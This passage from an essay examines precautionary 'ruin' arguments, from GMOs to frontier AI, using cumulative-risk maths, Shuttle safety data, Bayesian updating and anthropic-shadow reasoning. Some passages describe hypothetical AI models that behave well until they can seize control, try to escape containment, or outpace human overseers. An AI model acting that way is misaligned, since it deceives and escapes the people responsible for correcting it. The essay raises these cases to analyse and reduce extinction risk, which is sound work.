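To show that the rule is too absolute, Novella imagines an experiment that could give humanity cheap, clean fusion power but has a one in a trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would go ahead, and the risk from repeating such experiments gives little reason to disagree. Physicists would need to discover fusion only once, and even if they ran ten such experiments a year, it would take 69 billion years, about five times the present age of the universe, for ruin to become more likely than not.

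Taleb and colleagues could reply that one in a trillion is practically zero, but their cutoff is too vague for us to tell whether they would. Read has since made the rule less absolute. According to *The Precautionary Principle reworked* (2016), the Oxford Martin School's announcement of a talk he gave, the principle is aimed at "sane possibilities of ruin" and makes an exception for genuine triage, when no safe path is open. This helps exclude far-fetched dangers but doesn't set a threshold either.

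Prompted by public discussion of AI, Price (2023) proposes a graded rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that handles Novella's example more easily. The worse a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Under this rule, a tolerable probability of extinction would be tiny but not zero. The total risk could still creep up if someone applied the rule to each act separately, so it should apply to the probability of extinction over the whole series.

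Novella agrees with Taleb that, contrived cases aside, tolerance for a risk of human extinction should be essentially zero. His stronger objection is that GMOs carry no such risk. He says ecosystems have many ways of restoring their balance, so any harm is likely to be local and finite. Even invasive species, which he considers far riskier than GMOs, can devastate an ecosystem, but the ecosystem then settles into a new equilibrium. He compares introducing a GMO to falling one foot, which doesn't add up to a hundred-foot fall when repeated a hundred times.

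The comparison only partly answers Taleb and his co-authors. They agree that small shocks don't accumulate, as their coffee cup example illustrates, but they fear that one of the hundred introductions will itself be a shock large enough to cause ruin. A series of harmless introductions doesn't rule that out. Still, Novella has a good reason to doubt that any introduction could do so much damage. Even invasive species have not destroyed the living world, so anyone who says a modified soybean might do so needs to explain how.

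Novella also thinks the argument fails for human health, where all food carries some risk and regulators ask for a margin of safety. This objection is well supported. If a modified food made people ill, governments could take it off the market, as they did with several of the drugs that Taleb and his co-authors list as medical mistakes. Many people might suffer first, but humanity would recover.

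### Does the label decide the answer?

Taleb and colleagues sort risks into ordinary and ruinous in a table that lists "top-down engineered" and "human-made" among the features of ruinous risks. One could object that a genetically modified crop is engineered by definition, so the table places it with the ruinous risks before anyone has examined its effects.

Their treatment of nuclear power is a partial defence. A reactor is plainly engineered, yet they leave it outside the principle because its harm stays local, so the label doesn't decide the result alone. But it is their main basis for separating GMOs from ordinary crops, which also spread and which farmers also plant in vast monocultures.

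The distinction is less reliable there than they suggest. When Europeans brought potatoes and tomatoes across the Atlantic, they introduced them to ecosystems where they had never grown. Taleb and his co-authors answer that these crops had developed gradually in the Americas. But they also warn about diseases that jump from animals to humans, which are dangerous because the germs evolved in a different host. By that reasoning, a long history in one place is weak evidence of safety in another, and the risk from something that evolved naturally can have a very fat tail.

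"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" makes a strong case that modified genes can spread irreversibly, but a gene can spread around the world and do no harm. To show that GMOs threaten ruin, the paper would also need to give a plausible way for one to bring down the food supply or the whole ecosystem, and it mostly appeals to our ignorance instead. The principle survives this criticism, but its application to GMOs is much weaker.

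### Where frontier AI would fall

Frontier AI looks more like a GM crop than a small reactor. Companies offer their models online to users in many countries, and other businesses build the same models into their software, so one fault can appear in many places at once. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, like the plants in a field of identical potatoes. Models are also human-made and have no long natural history.

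Developers train a model by trial and error and keep what scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This resembles natural selection in some ways. But training selects quickly and under the developer's conditions, whereas Taleb and colleagues trust natural selection because it tests each change for a long time in the places where it has to survive.

Companies also release AI in steps, often to a small group first. Taleb and his co-authors approve of engineers who make small changes and test each one thoroughly in real use, and they cite the internet, Wikipedia and iPhone apps as successes. An AI company could fairly claim to be doing the same for many faults. If a model gives bad medical advice to a few thousand people, its developer can learn what to fix. Releasing in steps helps less with a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize control, because the early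 releases would look fine and the first visible failure might be irreversible.

As with GMOs, the ability to spread is not enough for ruin. A fault in a popular model could disrupt banks and hospitals worldwide without endangering the species. Frontier AI belongs in the fourth quadrant as an extinction risk only if something like an AI takeover is a real possibility. Read distinguishes real possibilities of disaster from merely logical ones, which nobody needs to guard against, but this distinction can't settle the matter when informed people disagree about which kind they face. By the 2014 criteria, anyone who shares Häggström's view of what such machines could do should demand that developers prove their models safe.

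Taleb himself didn't share this view when Walker asked him in about 2024. He said he had "problems with discussing AI in terms of precaution". He said that robots couldn't climb stairs and that people can shut down a computer, and he found it odd that those who had missed the danger of GMOs were now obsessed with AI. Walker replied that an AI able to automate AI research could improve itself and then solve problems like robotics. Taleb answered, "Okay, then let's see if it can do that." He thought the time for constraints would be after AI had shown it could, and that nobody should constrain research in advance.

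This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 argument, in which waiting for evidence of ruin is the central mistake. One defence is that Taleb consistently accepts research, since he opposes releasing GMOs into nature but not laboratory work on them. That defence is weaker for advanced AI, because part of the worry is that it could try to escape containment, which a modified plant in a sealed greenhouse can't do. A better defence is that he saw AI takeover as speculation, too remote to count as a risk. His disagreement with Häggström would then be about what AI can do, and people can recheck whether AI meets his own condition, the ability to improve itself, as the technology changes.

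His more recent warnings about AI are about financial risk. In February 2026 he told Bloomberg that investors were underpricing the risk of a large fall in the markets and that some software companies would probably go bankrupt (Kniazhevich, 2026, *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*). We know of no reliable statement in which any of his four co-authors applies the principle to AI, so we can't assume that they share his view.

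## Risks that rise or fall over the series

Taleb and colleagues warn that small risks of ruin add up to certain ruin, but they assume that the risk never falls below some fixed level. Real risks often change, because engineers fix the faults they find and each new version of a machine can bring new ones. If the risk falls fast enough, humanity could go on taking it forever and probably survive. A growing risk that looks negligible at first can cause ruin within a dozen or so exposures.

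The chance of surviving for ever depends on the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …, where *p*ₙ is the risk at the *n*th exposure, given survival of the earlier ones. If no single risk is 100%, this chance is above zero when the sum is finite and zero when the sum grows without limit.

The first half of the proof uses the fact that 1 − *p*, the chance of surviving an exposure with risk *p*, is never more than e⁻ᵖ. The chance of surviving a run of exposures is therefore at most e raised to the power of minus the sum of their risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

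If the sum is finite, the risks still to come must at some point add up to less than 50%. Cumulative risk can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, so anyone who gets that far has a better than even chance of surviving the rest. The chance of getting that far is above zero, because only a finite number of exposures come first and each leaves some chance of survival.

### Three series

The table compares a fixed risk with three that change.

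| Risk at each exposure | Cumulative risk after 10 | After 100 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 9.6% | 63.4% | certain ruin |
| 1%, halving each time | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1%, then 1%/2, 1%/3, 1%/4 … | 2.9% | 5.1% | certain ruin |
| 0.01%, doubling each time | 9.9% | certain ruin | certain ruin |

If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the sum (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on) approaches 2% but never exceeds it. Humanity could run this series for ever with about a 98% chance of survival. The total can also stay limited if the risk eventually falls more slowly than this. For example, dividing 1% by each of the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) gives risks that add up to about 1.6%.

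If the risk at each exposure is the starting risk divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, it falls too slowly to prevent eventual ruin. In the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, the third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2. So do the next four terms, the eight after those, and every later block that is twice as long as the one before. The total risk therefore grows without limit, which makes ruin certain in the end. With a starting risk of 1%, however, it takes about 7 × 10²⁹ exposures for ruin to become more likely than not. At one exposure a second, that is more than a trillion times the present age of the universe.

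The doubling risk starts a hundred times lower than the others, and after seven exposures the cumulative risk is still only 1.3%. It reaches 36% at the twelfth exposure and 62% at the thirteenth. (The doubling has to stop by the fifteenth, when the risk would exceed 100%.)

Ruin can be likely even when the risks in a series add up to a finite sum. If the risk starts at 40% and halves with each exposure, the chance of eventual ruin is 61%, and most of it comes from the first two exposures.

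A record of past exposures cannot show that the risks in a series have a finite sum. Two series can match for the first thousand exposures, after which the risk keeps falling in one and levels off above zero in the other. Anyone who claims that the total will stay low needs a reason to expect the risk to keep falling.

### The gambler who may never go broke

In classical ruin theory, a risk can recur indefinitely without making eventual ruin certain. Suppose a gambler starts with 100 units of money and bets one unit at a time, at even money, against a casino with unlimited funds. If he wins 51% of his bets, he will probably never go broke, even though he risks ruin for as long as he plays.

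Let *r* be the probability that his money ever falls one unit below its present level. He might lose the next bet, which has a 49% chance. Or he might win it and later fall by one unit twice, which has a probability of 0.51 × *r*². So

*r* = 0.49 + 0.51*r*²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 49/51. His money grows on average, which gives him some chance of never falling below where he started, so *r* must be 49/51. To go broke, he has to fall by one unit a hundred times, so the probability that he ever goes broke is (49/51)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. In a fair game, the only solution is 1, so he is certain to go broke eventually.

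Most of the gambler's risk of going broke comes early. After 10,000 bets he will have about 300 units on average, and with 300 units his chance of ever going broke is about 6 in a million.

He is safe only because he keeps his bets small while his money grows. If he doubled his stake every time his money doubled, he would start each stage with a hundred stakes in hand and the same risk, about 1.8%, of going broke before the next doubling. He would still have the same edge over the casino, but he would be certain to go broke eventually.

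Lundberg's inequality gives insurers a similar guarantee. An insurer with a starting reserve *u* goes bankrupt with a probability of at most

e⁻ᴿᵘ

over unlimited time. *R* is a positive number that depends on how far premiums exceed expected claims and on how much the claims vary. For the gambler, *R* is the natural logarithm of 51/49, about 0.04, and the bound is exact. For an insurer, suppose claims arrive at random, their sizes follow an exponential distribution, and premiums are 10% higher than expected claims. A reserve worth 50 average claims then keeps the probability of bankruptcy below 1.1%, and a reserve worth 100 keeps it below about 0.01%.

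This guarantee fails if the claims have a fat tail, because no positive *R* then satisfies the inequality. The insurer still has a chance of lasting forever, but its reserve protects it much less. If claims twice as large are a quarter as likely, doubling an already large reserve only cuts the probability of ruin by about half.

Someone who keeps running a risk of ruin will not necessarily be ruined. A gambler or an insurer can go on forever because each success adds to their reserves, which makes the next failure easier to survive. Humanity has no such reserve, so its risk can fall only if people get better at preventing extinction. We can sometimes measure how quickly people learn to make a dangerous technology safer.

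### What happened with the Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that before the Challenger accident, managers put the probability of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

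Both groups were too optimistic. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate the actual risk at important points in the programme. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give her estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper report that an earlier internal version of the study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 by the end.

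Those early figures are compatible with NASA losing only one of the first 25 flights, if it had moderately good luck. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, we would expect two or three losses, but there is a 27% chance of no more than one.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, rather than smoothly with experience as engineers often expect of a new machine. It hardly improved over the first 25 flights, and then the redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. Smaller reductions followed. Then NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the external fuel tank, and more debris began to strike the orbiter, which raised the risk of losing a crew by about 80%. A piece of this foam later punctured Columbia's wing, and the changes NASA made after that accident cut the risk by about 35%.

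Over the whole programme, the risk per flight fell almost tenfold. Even so, a series of extinction risks that fell in the same way would almost certainly end in extinction. In the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*, NASA assumes that the risk of losing a new spacecraft levels off after 100 to 150 flights. If the risk stayed at 1 in 90, the chance of at least one loss would pass 50% within 63 flights.

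A longer decline would not have helped much either. In the 2014 conference version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues fitted the Shuttle's risk with a curve that starts at 13% and halves about every 40 flights. If the risk had followed that curve for ever, it would have added up to a finite total of about seven expected losses, and the chance of never losing a Shuttle would have been about 1 in 1,600. Starting at 13%, the risk would have to halve much more often to give a good chance of lasting survival.

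The Shuttle also became safer because engineers could learn from its disasters, whereas no one would be left to learn from human extinction. The two largest safety gains that Hamlin reports came after the two disasters, once their causes were known. Benjamin and colleagues found that other rockets improved at much the same rate, which they attribute to the policy of removing each hidden danger as soon as it became apparent. Across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with a long-run average of about 7%.

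Near misses can teach people too, but NASA made poor use of them. Before the Challenger accident, it knew that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident, it knew that falling foam could damage the orbiter. Jones describes how managers came to treat O-ring damage as normal and gave a low priority to redesigning the rings. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have shown.

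The Delta rocket is a more hopeful example. Its predecessor, Thor, failed in five of its first ten launches. Delta's engineers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable and had removed most of the unknown dangers by its first flight. AI developers could similarly learn from failures in weaker models, as long as stronger models go wrong for the same reasons. But a fault that matters only in a model strong enough to seize control might never show up in a weaker one.

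Groen (2011), in *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy*, points out that most of the risk in a new design comes from what its makers don't yet know about it, rather than from random failures. If every AI model shared one hidden flaw, removing it could lower the risk for all later models. But if each model had a new design, its makers would have to start learning again.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

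Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety and security, thinks developers will always face something close to the second possibility. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared controlling superintelligent AI, which surpasses people at everything, to building a "perpetual safety machine". He said this is impossible, as it is with a perpetual motion machine.

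Yampolskiy allowed that developers might do a good job with GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7. But the systems would go on improving, learning and eventually modifying themselves, while also dealing with a changing world and with people who wanted to misuse them. Safety would have to hold through every change, because there is no second chance after extinction, whereas someone whose bank account is hacked can get a new card and move on. Defenders would have to protect everything, since an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Yampolskiy thinks people can keep up for a while but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence will grow too wide.

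*Designing for perpetual control* quotes him describing the problem another way, as guaranteeing that each "new iteration is just as safe" as the one before. The post calls a machine that keeps altering itself in response to the world a "perpetual learning machine". Company releases would then be only part of the series, because a single system could create new exposures every time it changed itself, far faster than any company releases products.

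In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy argues on technical grounds that the control problem has no solution. He says we can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe, and he considers anything less inadequate when extinction is at stake.

Even if he is right that no AI will ever be perfectly safe, it doesn't follow that extinction is certain. The halving series also has a risk above zero at every exposure, and humanity survives it 98% of the time. To show that extinction is nearly certain, he needs to show that the risk stays above some fixed level, or at least that it falls too slowly for the sum of the risks to be finite.

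If people fall further behind AI in intelligence with each version, as Yampolskiy claims, the risk should rise. He made a similar point to Fridman, who objected that making a chatbot do something its developers didn't intend is a long way from killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that today's systems do limited damage because they have limited abilities, and that failures of more capable systems would do more. On this account, the possible damage grows with each model, so the series never becomes safer.

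This is a serious argument, but it leaves out ways that greater ability could reduce the risk. Developers can use AI to look for faults in AI, so their defences may improve as well. Many failures would be harmless even in a very capable system. Yampolskiy told Fridman that developers would need software with "zero bugs" for a hundred years or more, but they would only need it to have no fatal bugs, or to have safeguards that catch those in time.

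The comparison with perpetual motion is also weaker than it sounds. We know a perpetual motion machine is impossible because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists have tested for well over a century. No comparably well-established law rules out a continuing fall in the risk from successive AI systems, so the analogy depends on the technical case that the risk can't keep falling.

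### The reply that there is only one transition

Other people accept that advanced AI could kill everyone but deny that the danger lasts forever. *On extinction risk over time and AI* applies the ruin argument to AI development. A commenter replied that for an AI laboratory, success is "not just another draw out of the extinction urn", because it could bring lasting safety with no more draws.

The two sides are talking about different kinds of risk. A *one-off risk* is taken once, during a transition, while a *standing risk* continues for as long as some condition lasts. If building the first superintelligent AI carries a 10% chance of extinction and nothing dangerous follows, the cumulative risk stays at 10%. But if the world afterwards carries a standing risk of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk passes 50% after 588 years.

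The danger might plausibly end if one of the models cared about human survival. An AI with a goal usually has a reason to preserve it, since a successor with a different goal would not pursue the original. An AI that cared about human survival would therefore try to make sure that its successors did too. It might also be much better than we are at checking them, and could help people prevent others from building dangerous systems.

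Yampolskiy's argument still applies to parts of this scenario. A well-aligned AI that designs a more capable one faces the same problem its makers did, and it could make subtler mistakes. It might also behave well for years and then meet a situation unlike anything in its training. In either case, nobody could be sure at the time that the transition had succeeded.

The commenter's reply also depends on what everyone else does. If one company builds a safe system but its rivals keep releasing unsafe ones, the series continues. To end it, the safe system or the people who control it would have to protect humanity from all the unsafe ones. That may require great power, which would be dangerous if the system were less safe than it seemed.

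A simple model puts the two positions together. Suppose each release has a probability *p* of causing extinction and a probability *s* of ending the series safely, and otherwise leaves things as they were. Let *Q* be the probability that the series eventually ends in extinction. Then

*Q* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *s*)*Q*

which gives *Q* = *p*/(*p* + *s*). If each release has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 9% chance of ending the danger, the series ends in extinction 10% of the time. If both chances are 1%, it does so half the time. If *s* is zero, extinction is certain, as long as the releases continue.

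In terms of this model, Yampolskiy thinks *s* is zero and the commenter thinks it is substantial. Even a small *s* is enough to avoid certain ruin, because the longer humanity survives, the more likely the series has already ended, which keeps the sum of the risks finite. But a small *s* doesn't make the releases acceptable. With a 1% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a safe ending at each release, the series still has a 91% chance of ending in extinction.

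If the single-transition view is right, the argument from repetition is much weaker, and people should judge the transition on its own risk and benefits. That risk could still be a reason to refuse, as it was for Häggström's taxi passenger.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct evidence would come from watching AI systems train their successors. Researchers could give a small system a harmless goal, let it train a new system to share that goal, and have each new system do the same for many generations. If each system corrected its predecessor's errors, so that the goal drifted less each generation, the single-transition view would gain support. If the drift stayed the same or grew, the results would support Yampolskiy's view. But small systems can't take control of the world, so the experiment would miss any danger that appears only in systems that can.

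Researchers could also test Yampolskiy's claim about the gap in intelligence by planting known faults in a range of AI systems, asking weaker overseers to find them, and measuring how the success rate changes as the gap widens. A rate that fell towards zero even when the overseers had the best available tools would be strong evidence for his claim. If the overseers could keep up by using AI systems they already had good reason to trust, it would be hard to argue that control must eventually fail.

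To learn whether other developers would stop once someone had built a safe system, we would have to look at how companies and governments behave, because experiments on AI can't show this. If they agreed on limits and kept to them even when a rival seemed to be gaining, that would be a reason to think the series could end. But if companies kept releasing systems that failed safety tests while a safer alternative was available, the commenter's hope of "no future draws" would look unrealistic, however good the best system was.

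A run of safe releases would do little to decide between the two views. Yampolskiy expects developers to succeed for a while, and people who believe in a single transition can say the transition hasn't happened yet.

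## What surviving earlier exposures shows

A run of safe releases is evidence about how dangerous each release is, though it may not tell us whether the series will ever end. Nobody knows *p* for a frontier AI model. At best we have a range of possible values, some more plausible than others, and each safe release makes the high values less plausible. How much less depends mainly on how plausible we thought each value was to begin with.

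### A danger that every release shares

Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the models share a flaw that gives each release a 5% risk of extinction, and a 90% chance that no release carries any risk. The cumulative risk over 100 releases is just under 10%, because the flaw would almost certainly cause extinction by then but has only a 10% chance of existing. Further releases can't raise the total above 10%. Compounding the average per-release risk of 0.5% over 100 releases would wrongly give 39%.

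Compounding a 0.5% risk over every release gives the wrong total here, because 0.5% is the risk of only the first release. After 20 safe releases, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 3.8%, and the risk from the next release is 0.19%. After 50, the figures are 0.8% and 0.04%.

This matters for the claim that a few dozen releases at 2% each would probably kill everyone. The claim is correct if 2% is the known risk of each release. But someone might arrive at 2% by thinking there is a 10% chance that an AI takeover is possible at all and that, if it is, each release carries a 20% risk. The cumulative risk is then about 9% after ten releases and levels off at 10%. That is still an appalling chance of extinction, but it isn't near-certainty, and the early releases account for most of it.

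Taleb and colleagues' point that doubt calls for caution still holds. Someone who was sure that *p* is 0.1% might come to think there is a 10% chance that it is really 5%. Her cumulative risk over 100 releases would rise from 9.5% to 18.5%, so she should be more worried. But if she compounded her new average of 0.59%, she would get 45%, which is far too high. When *p* is the same for every release but unknown, compounding its average never understates the total risk and can greatly overstate it.

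### Learning from survival

Suppose we start with no idea what *p* is and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a known *p*, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the possible values of *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of surviving *n* + 1 exposures is 1/(*n* + 2). Someone who has already survived *n* exposures therefore has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of surviving the next one and a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of dying from it. The chance of dying is one half at the first exposure, 1 in 12 after surviving ten, and about 1% after surviving a hundred.

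Surviving earlier exposures lowers our estimate of *p* but doesn't change the true *p*. The estimate falls so slowly that we should still expect ruin eventually, because the sum of the successive estimates (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on) grows without limit. After *n* safe exposures, the chance of surviving another *n* is only slightly better than even.

If the risk *p* is constant, indefinite survival is possible only if *p* is exactly zero, as *Survival Strategies* (2008) also notes. This is still true when we don't know *p*. The probability of surviving for ever then equals the probability we initially gave to *p* being exactly zero. If we treat all values of *p* as equally likely, that probability is zero, so eventual ruin is certain.

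Someone might reasonably give some weight to *p* being exactly zero, since a feared disaster can turn out to be physically impossible. Suppose she gives this a 10% probability and spreads the other 90% evenly over risks between 0 and 100%. After only eight safe releases, she should think there is a 50% chance that there is no risk at all, and after a hundred she should be 92% sure of it. Eight releases seem far too few to justify such a large change. They have this effect because she initially put nearly half her belief on risks above 50%, and eight safe releases would be very unlikely if the risk were that high.

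A more realistic starting point gives a very different result. If she thinks *p* lies between 0 and 1%, with every value in that range equally likely, a hundred safe releases lower her estimate of the risk from the next one only from 0.50% to 0.42%. She learns little from them because she would have expected a clean record anyway.

Starting assumptions meant to be neutral don't solve this problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which deals with cases where nothing has gone wrong yet, shows that different "noninformative" assumptions can give conflicting results. After a hundred safe exposures, treating all values of the risk as equally likely puts the risk from the next exposure at 0.98%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts it at 0.50%. The paper recommends using everything we know to choose the starting assumption, because it is "better to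 be candid than conservative".

For software whose failure could kill people, assessors can instead find the worst case among all the starting assumptions they consider defensible. Salako (2025) works out such worst cases for the probability that a program will keep running without failure, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

For example, suppose assessors agree only that there is a 90% chance that *p* is at most 1 in 10,000. Before any releases, the worst case is a 10% chance that disaster is certain, so the first release carries a risk of about 10%. A hundred safe releases rule out certain disaster, and the worst-case risk for the next release falls to about 1 in 2,000. The worst remaining possibility is a *p* of about 1%, which is high enough to matter but low enough for a hundred safe releases to be unsurprising.

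### How much a clean record can rule out

Classical statistics doesn't require a starting assumption about *p*. Statisticians instead reject any value of *p* that would have made the record too unlikely, which by convention means a less than 5% chance. If *p* were 10%, thirty exposures would pass without disaster only about 4% of the time. Thirty uneventful exposures therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above about 10% per exposure.

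For *n* exposures, the limit is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. For small risks, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly at the time, and some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died. A surgeon with a hundred operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but a rate of 3% might still be much worse than the operation's true rate elsewhere.

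Showing in this way that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uneventful exposures, or 3,000 years at ten releases a year. A developer who claims that a model's extinction risk is this low therefore has to argue from how the model works and what it can do, because the record of past releases is too short to support the claim.

The limit shows how much risk a record leaves open, so it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate of the risk. Thirty safe releases give a limit of 10% per release, but they are also compatible with no risk at all. Using 10% in the survival formula would make another hundred releases look almost certain to kill everyone.

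*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism builds up when people combine several such limits. Suppose a rocket has five critical parts and flies 300 times without any of them failing. The rule gives each part a maximum failure rate of 1%, which adds up to 5% for the rocket. But the whole rocket also flew 300 times without a failure, so applying the rule to it directly gives a limit of 1%.

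### The Russian roulette fallacy

Taleb and colleagues warn against treating survival as proof of safety, which they call the "Russian roulette fallacy". Playing with a giant revolver isn't safe, or a good way to make money, just because the last player survived. Someone who crosses a road in a blindfold and earmuffs may well reach the other side, but the crossing is still dangerous. Similarly, a recent period without war doesn't show that a country can do without an army.

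One defence of GM crops is that people have brought many species to Europe from the Americas since the sixteenth century without causing an environmental disaster, so there is no reason to expect one now. Taleb and colleagues reply that even many trials without ruin don't show that the next one is safe. A single disaster would refute a claim of safety, but supporting the claim takes a very large number of successes if the suspected risk is small.

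They are right about this asymmetry, but they overstate it when they write that "a counterexample is not evidence in the risk domain". Survival is evidence against a risk, but it is weak evidence if the risk is small. Suppose a revolver is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet in six chambers, and that somebody spins the cylinder before each pull. Ten pulls without a shot lower the chance that it is loaded from 50% to 14%, and 25 lower it to 1%. With a hundred chambers, ten safe pulls would lower it only to 47%.

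Their own reason for trusting nature is that natural variation has a long enough record for its safety to be statistically significant. That reasoning makes sense only if survival is evidence. Their disagreement with defenders of GM crops is therefore about how long a record has to be and whether the earlier cases were similar enough to count.

### When the earlier models were weaker

These calculations all assume that the exposures are alike. Someone who has crossed a frozen pond on foot a hundred times has good evidence that the ice will hold her tomorrow in the same weather, but very little evidence that it will hold a truck.

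In the shared-flaw example, twenty safe releases reduced the chance of danger from 10% to 3.8% because a dangerous series would have produced a disaster by then 64% of the time. Suppose instead that the flaw can cause extinction only in a model capable of seizing control, and that none of the first hundred models is capable of that. Those releases would have been safe whether or not the flaw existed, so the chance that it exists is still 10% after the hundredth. The first model capable of seizing control then carries the same 0.5% risk as it would with no earlier releases.

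A weaker model's record is usually at least weak evidence about the risk from a stronger one. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so a safe release is some evidence that it lies above that model's capability. This helps a little in judging the next model if it is only slightly more capable, and much less if the jump is large. The record would be most useful if developers kept releasing models of about the same capability, but frontier developers generally try to increase it.

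### Nobody left to record a failure

A surgeon can record a patient's death, but nobody would be left to record a release that caused extinction. Any record of past releases that someone can read therefore includes only releases that didn't kill everyone.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that we underestimate the rate of natural disasters that could wipe us out, because we can only observe a past that we survived. Their example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Among a hundred planets like Earth, fifty would have the eruption within a million years, and the inhabitants would survive on only five of those. The inhabitants of the other fifty would all survive. Five of the 55 planets with survivors would therefore show an eruption, a rate of about 9%, when the true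 rate is 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

The *anthropic shadow* is the part of a planet's possible history that no inhabitant could observe, because there would be no inhabitants if it had happened. The deadlier a type of event is, the more the historical record tends to understate its rate. If nobody could survive the event, no inhabited planet has one in its past, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

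They think the bias affects estimates of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, so far as those estimates rely on traces found on Earth. We could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, for example, because we wouldn't be here. The bias matters much less where there is other evidence. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star, for instance, by counting the stars near the Sun.

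Ćirković and colleagues also apply the argument to particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders couldn't destroy the world, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should not reassure us, since we would find the Earth intact however dangerous such collisions were. If they are right, safe AI releases are no evidence about extinction risk either, and the same objection applies to Taleb and his co-authors, who base their trust in nature on the Earth's long survival. Taleb and his co-authors add that "otherwise we would not be here", which is the reason Ćirković and colleagues consider that survival unreliable as evidence.

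### The case against the shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. Someone who sees a coin land tails a thousand times in a row should conclude that heads is very unlikely. Similarly, he thinks a long history without a fatal eruption is evidence that such eruptions are rare.

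His main thought experiment concerns Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened there. Both study the Earth's geological record. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings, so the shadow doesn't affect her, and she can treat the record as evidence. Jack has the same record and knows everything relevant that she knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes. So Jack should reach the same estimate of the eruption risk as Jill.

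Thomas explains why this case differs from real cases of survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence about the diet, because he would have found only survivors whether or not the diet helped. If he had picked ten people on the diet at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive evidence that the diet helps.

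According to Thomas, the 5.5-fold error comes from counting only half the evidence. Suppose, as before, that a planet has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, and that its record shows one eruption in eleven periods. Among surviving planets, this record is about four times as common if the true rate is 1 in 2 as it is if the rate is 1 in 11, because survivors at the higher rate must have had unusually few eruptions. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But a planet with the lower rate is about 280 times as likely to survive. Together, the two facts favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio we would get for a coin that landed heads once in eleven flips.

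Before Thomas, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* had reached a similar conclusion, that the simple estimate from the record is "probably ok after all", though its author thought there was a high chance of having missed something.

Thomas assumes that if we know an event has a 50% chance, we should normally be 50% confident that it will happen, and he admits that this premise is contested. Some philosophers would start from the position of someone who doesn't yet know which person they are. Learning that you are one particular person is ten times as likely in a world of ten people as in a world of a hundred, so on some views it favours worlds with few people. Disasters reduce the number of people who ever live, so this reasoning could make them seem more likely than their known chance. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about coins would then depend on whether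 each toss affects the future population, which is hard to accept.

His argument is more convincing, because anyone who holds the opposing view has to explain why Jack and Jill should disagree about a volcano after studying the same rocks. It implies that safe AI releases are ordinary evidence about extinction risk. The rule of three still limits how much they show, as does the fact that earlier models were weaker.

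### How low the natural risk must be

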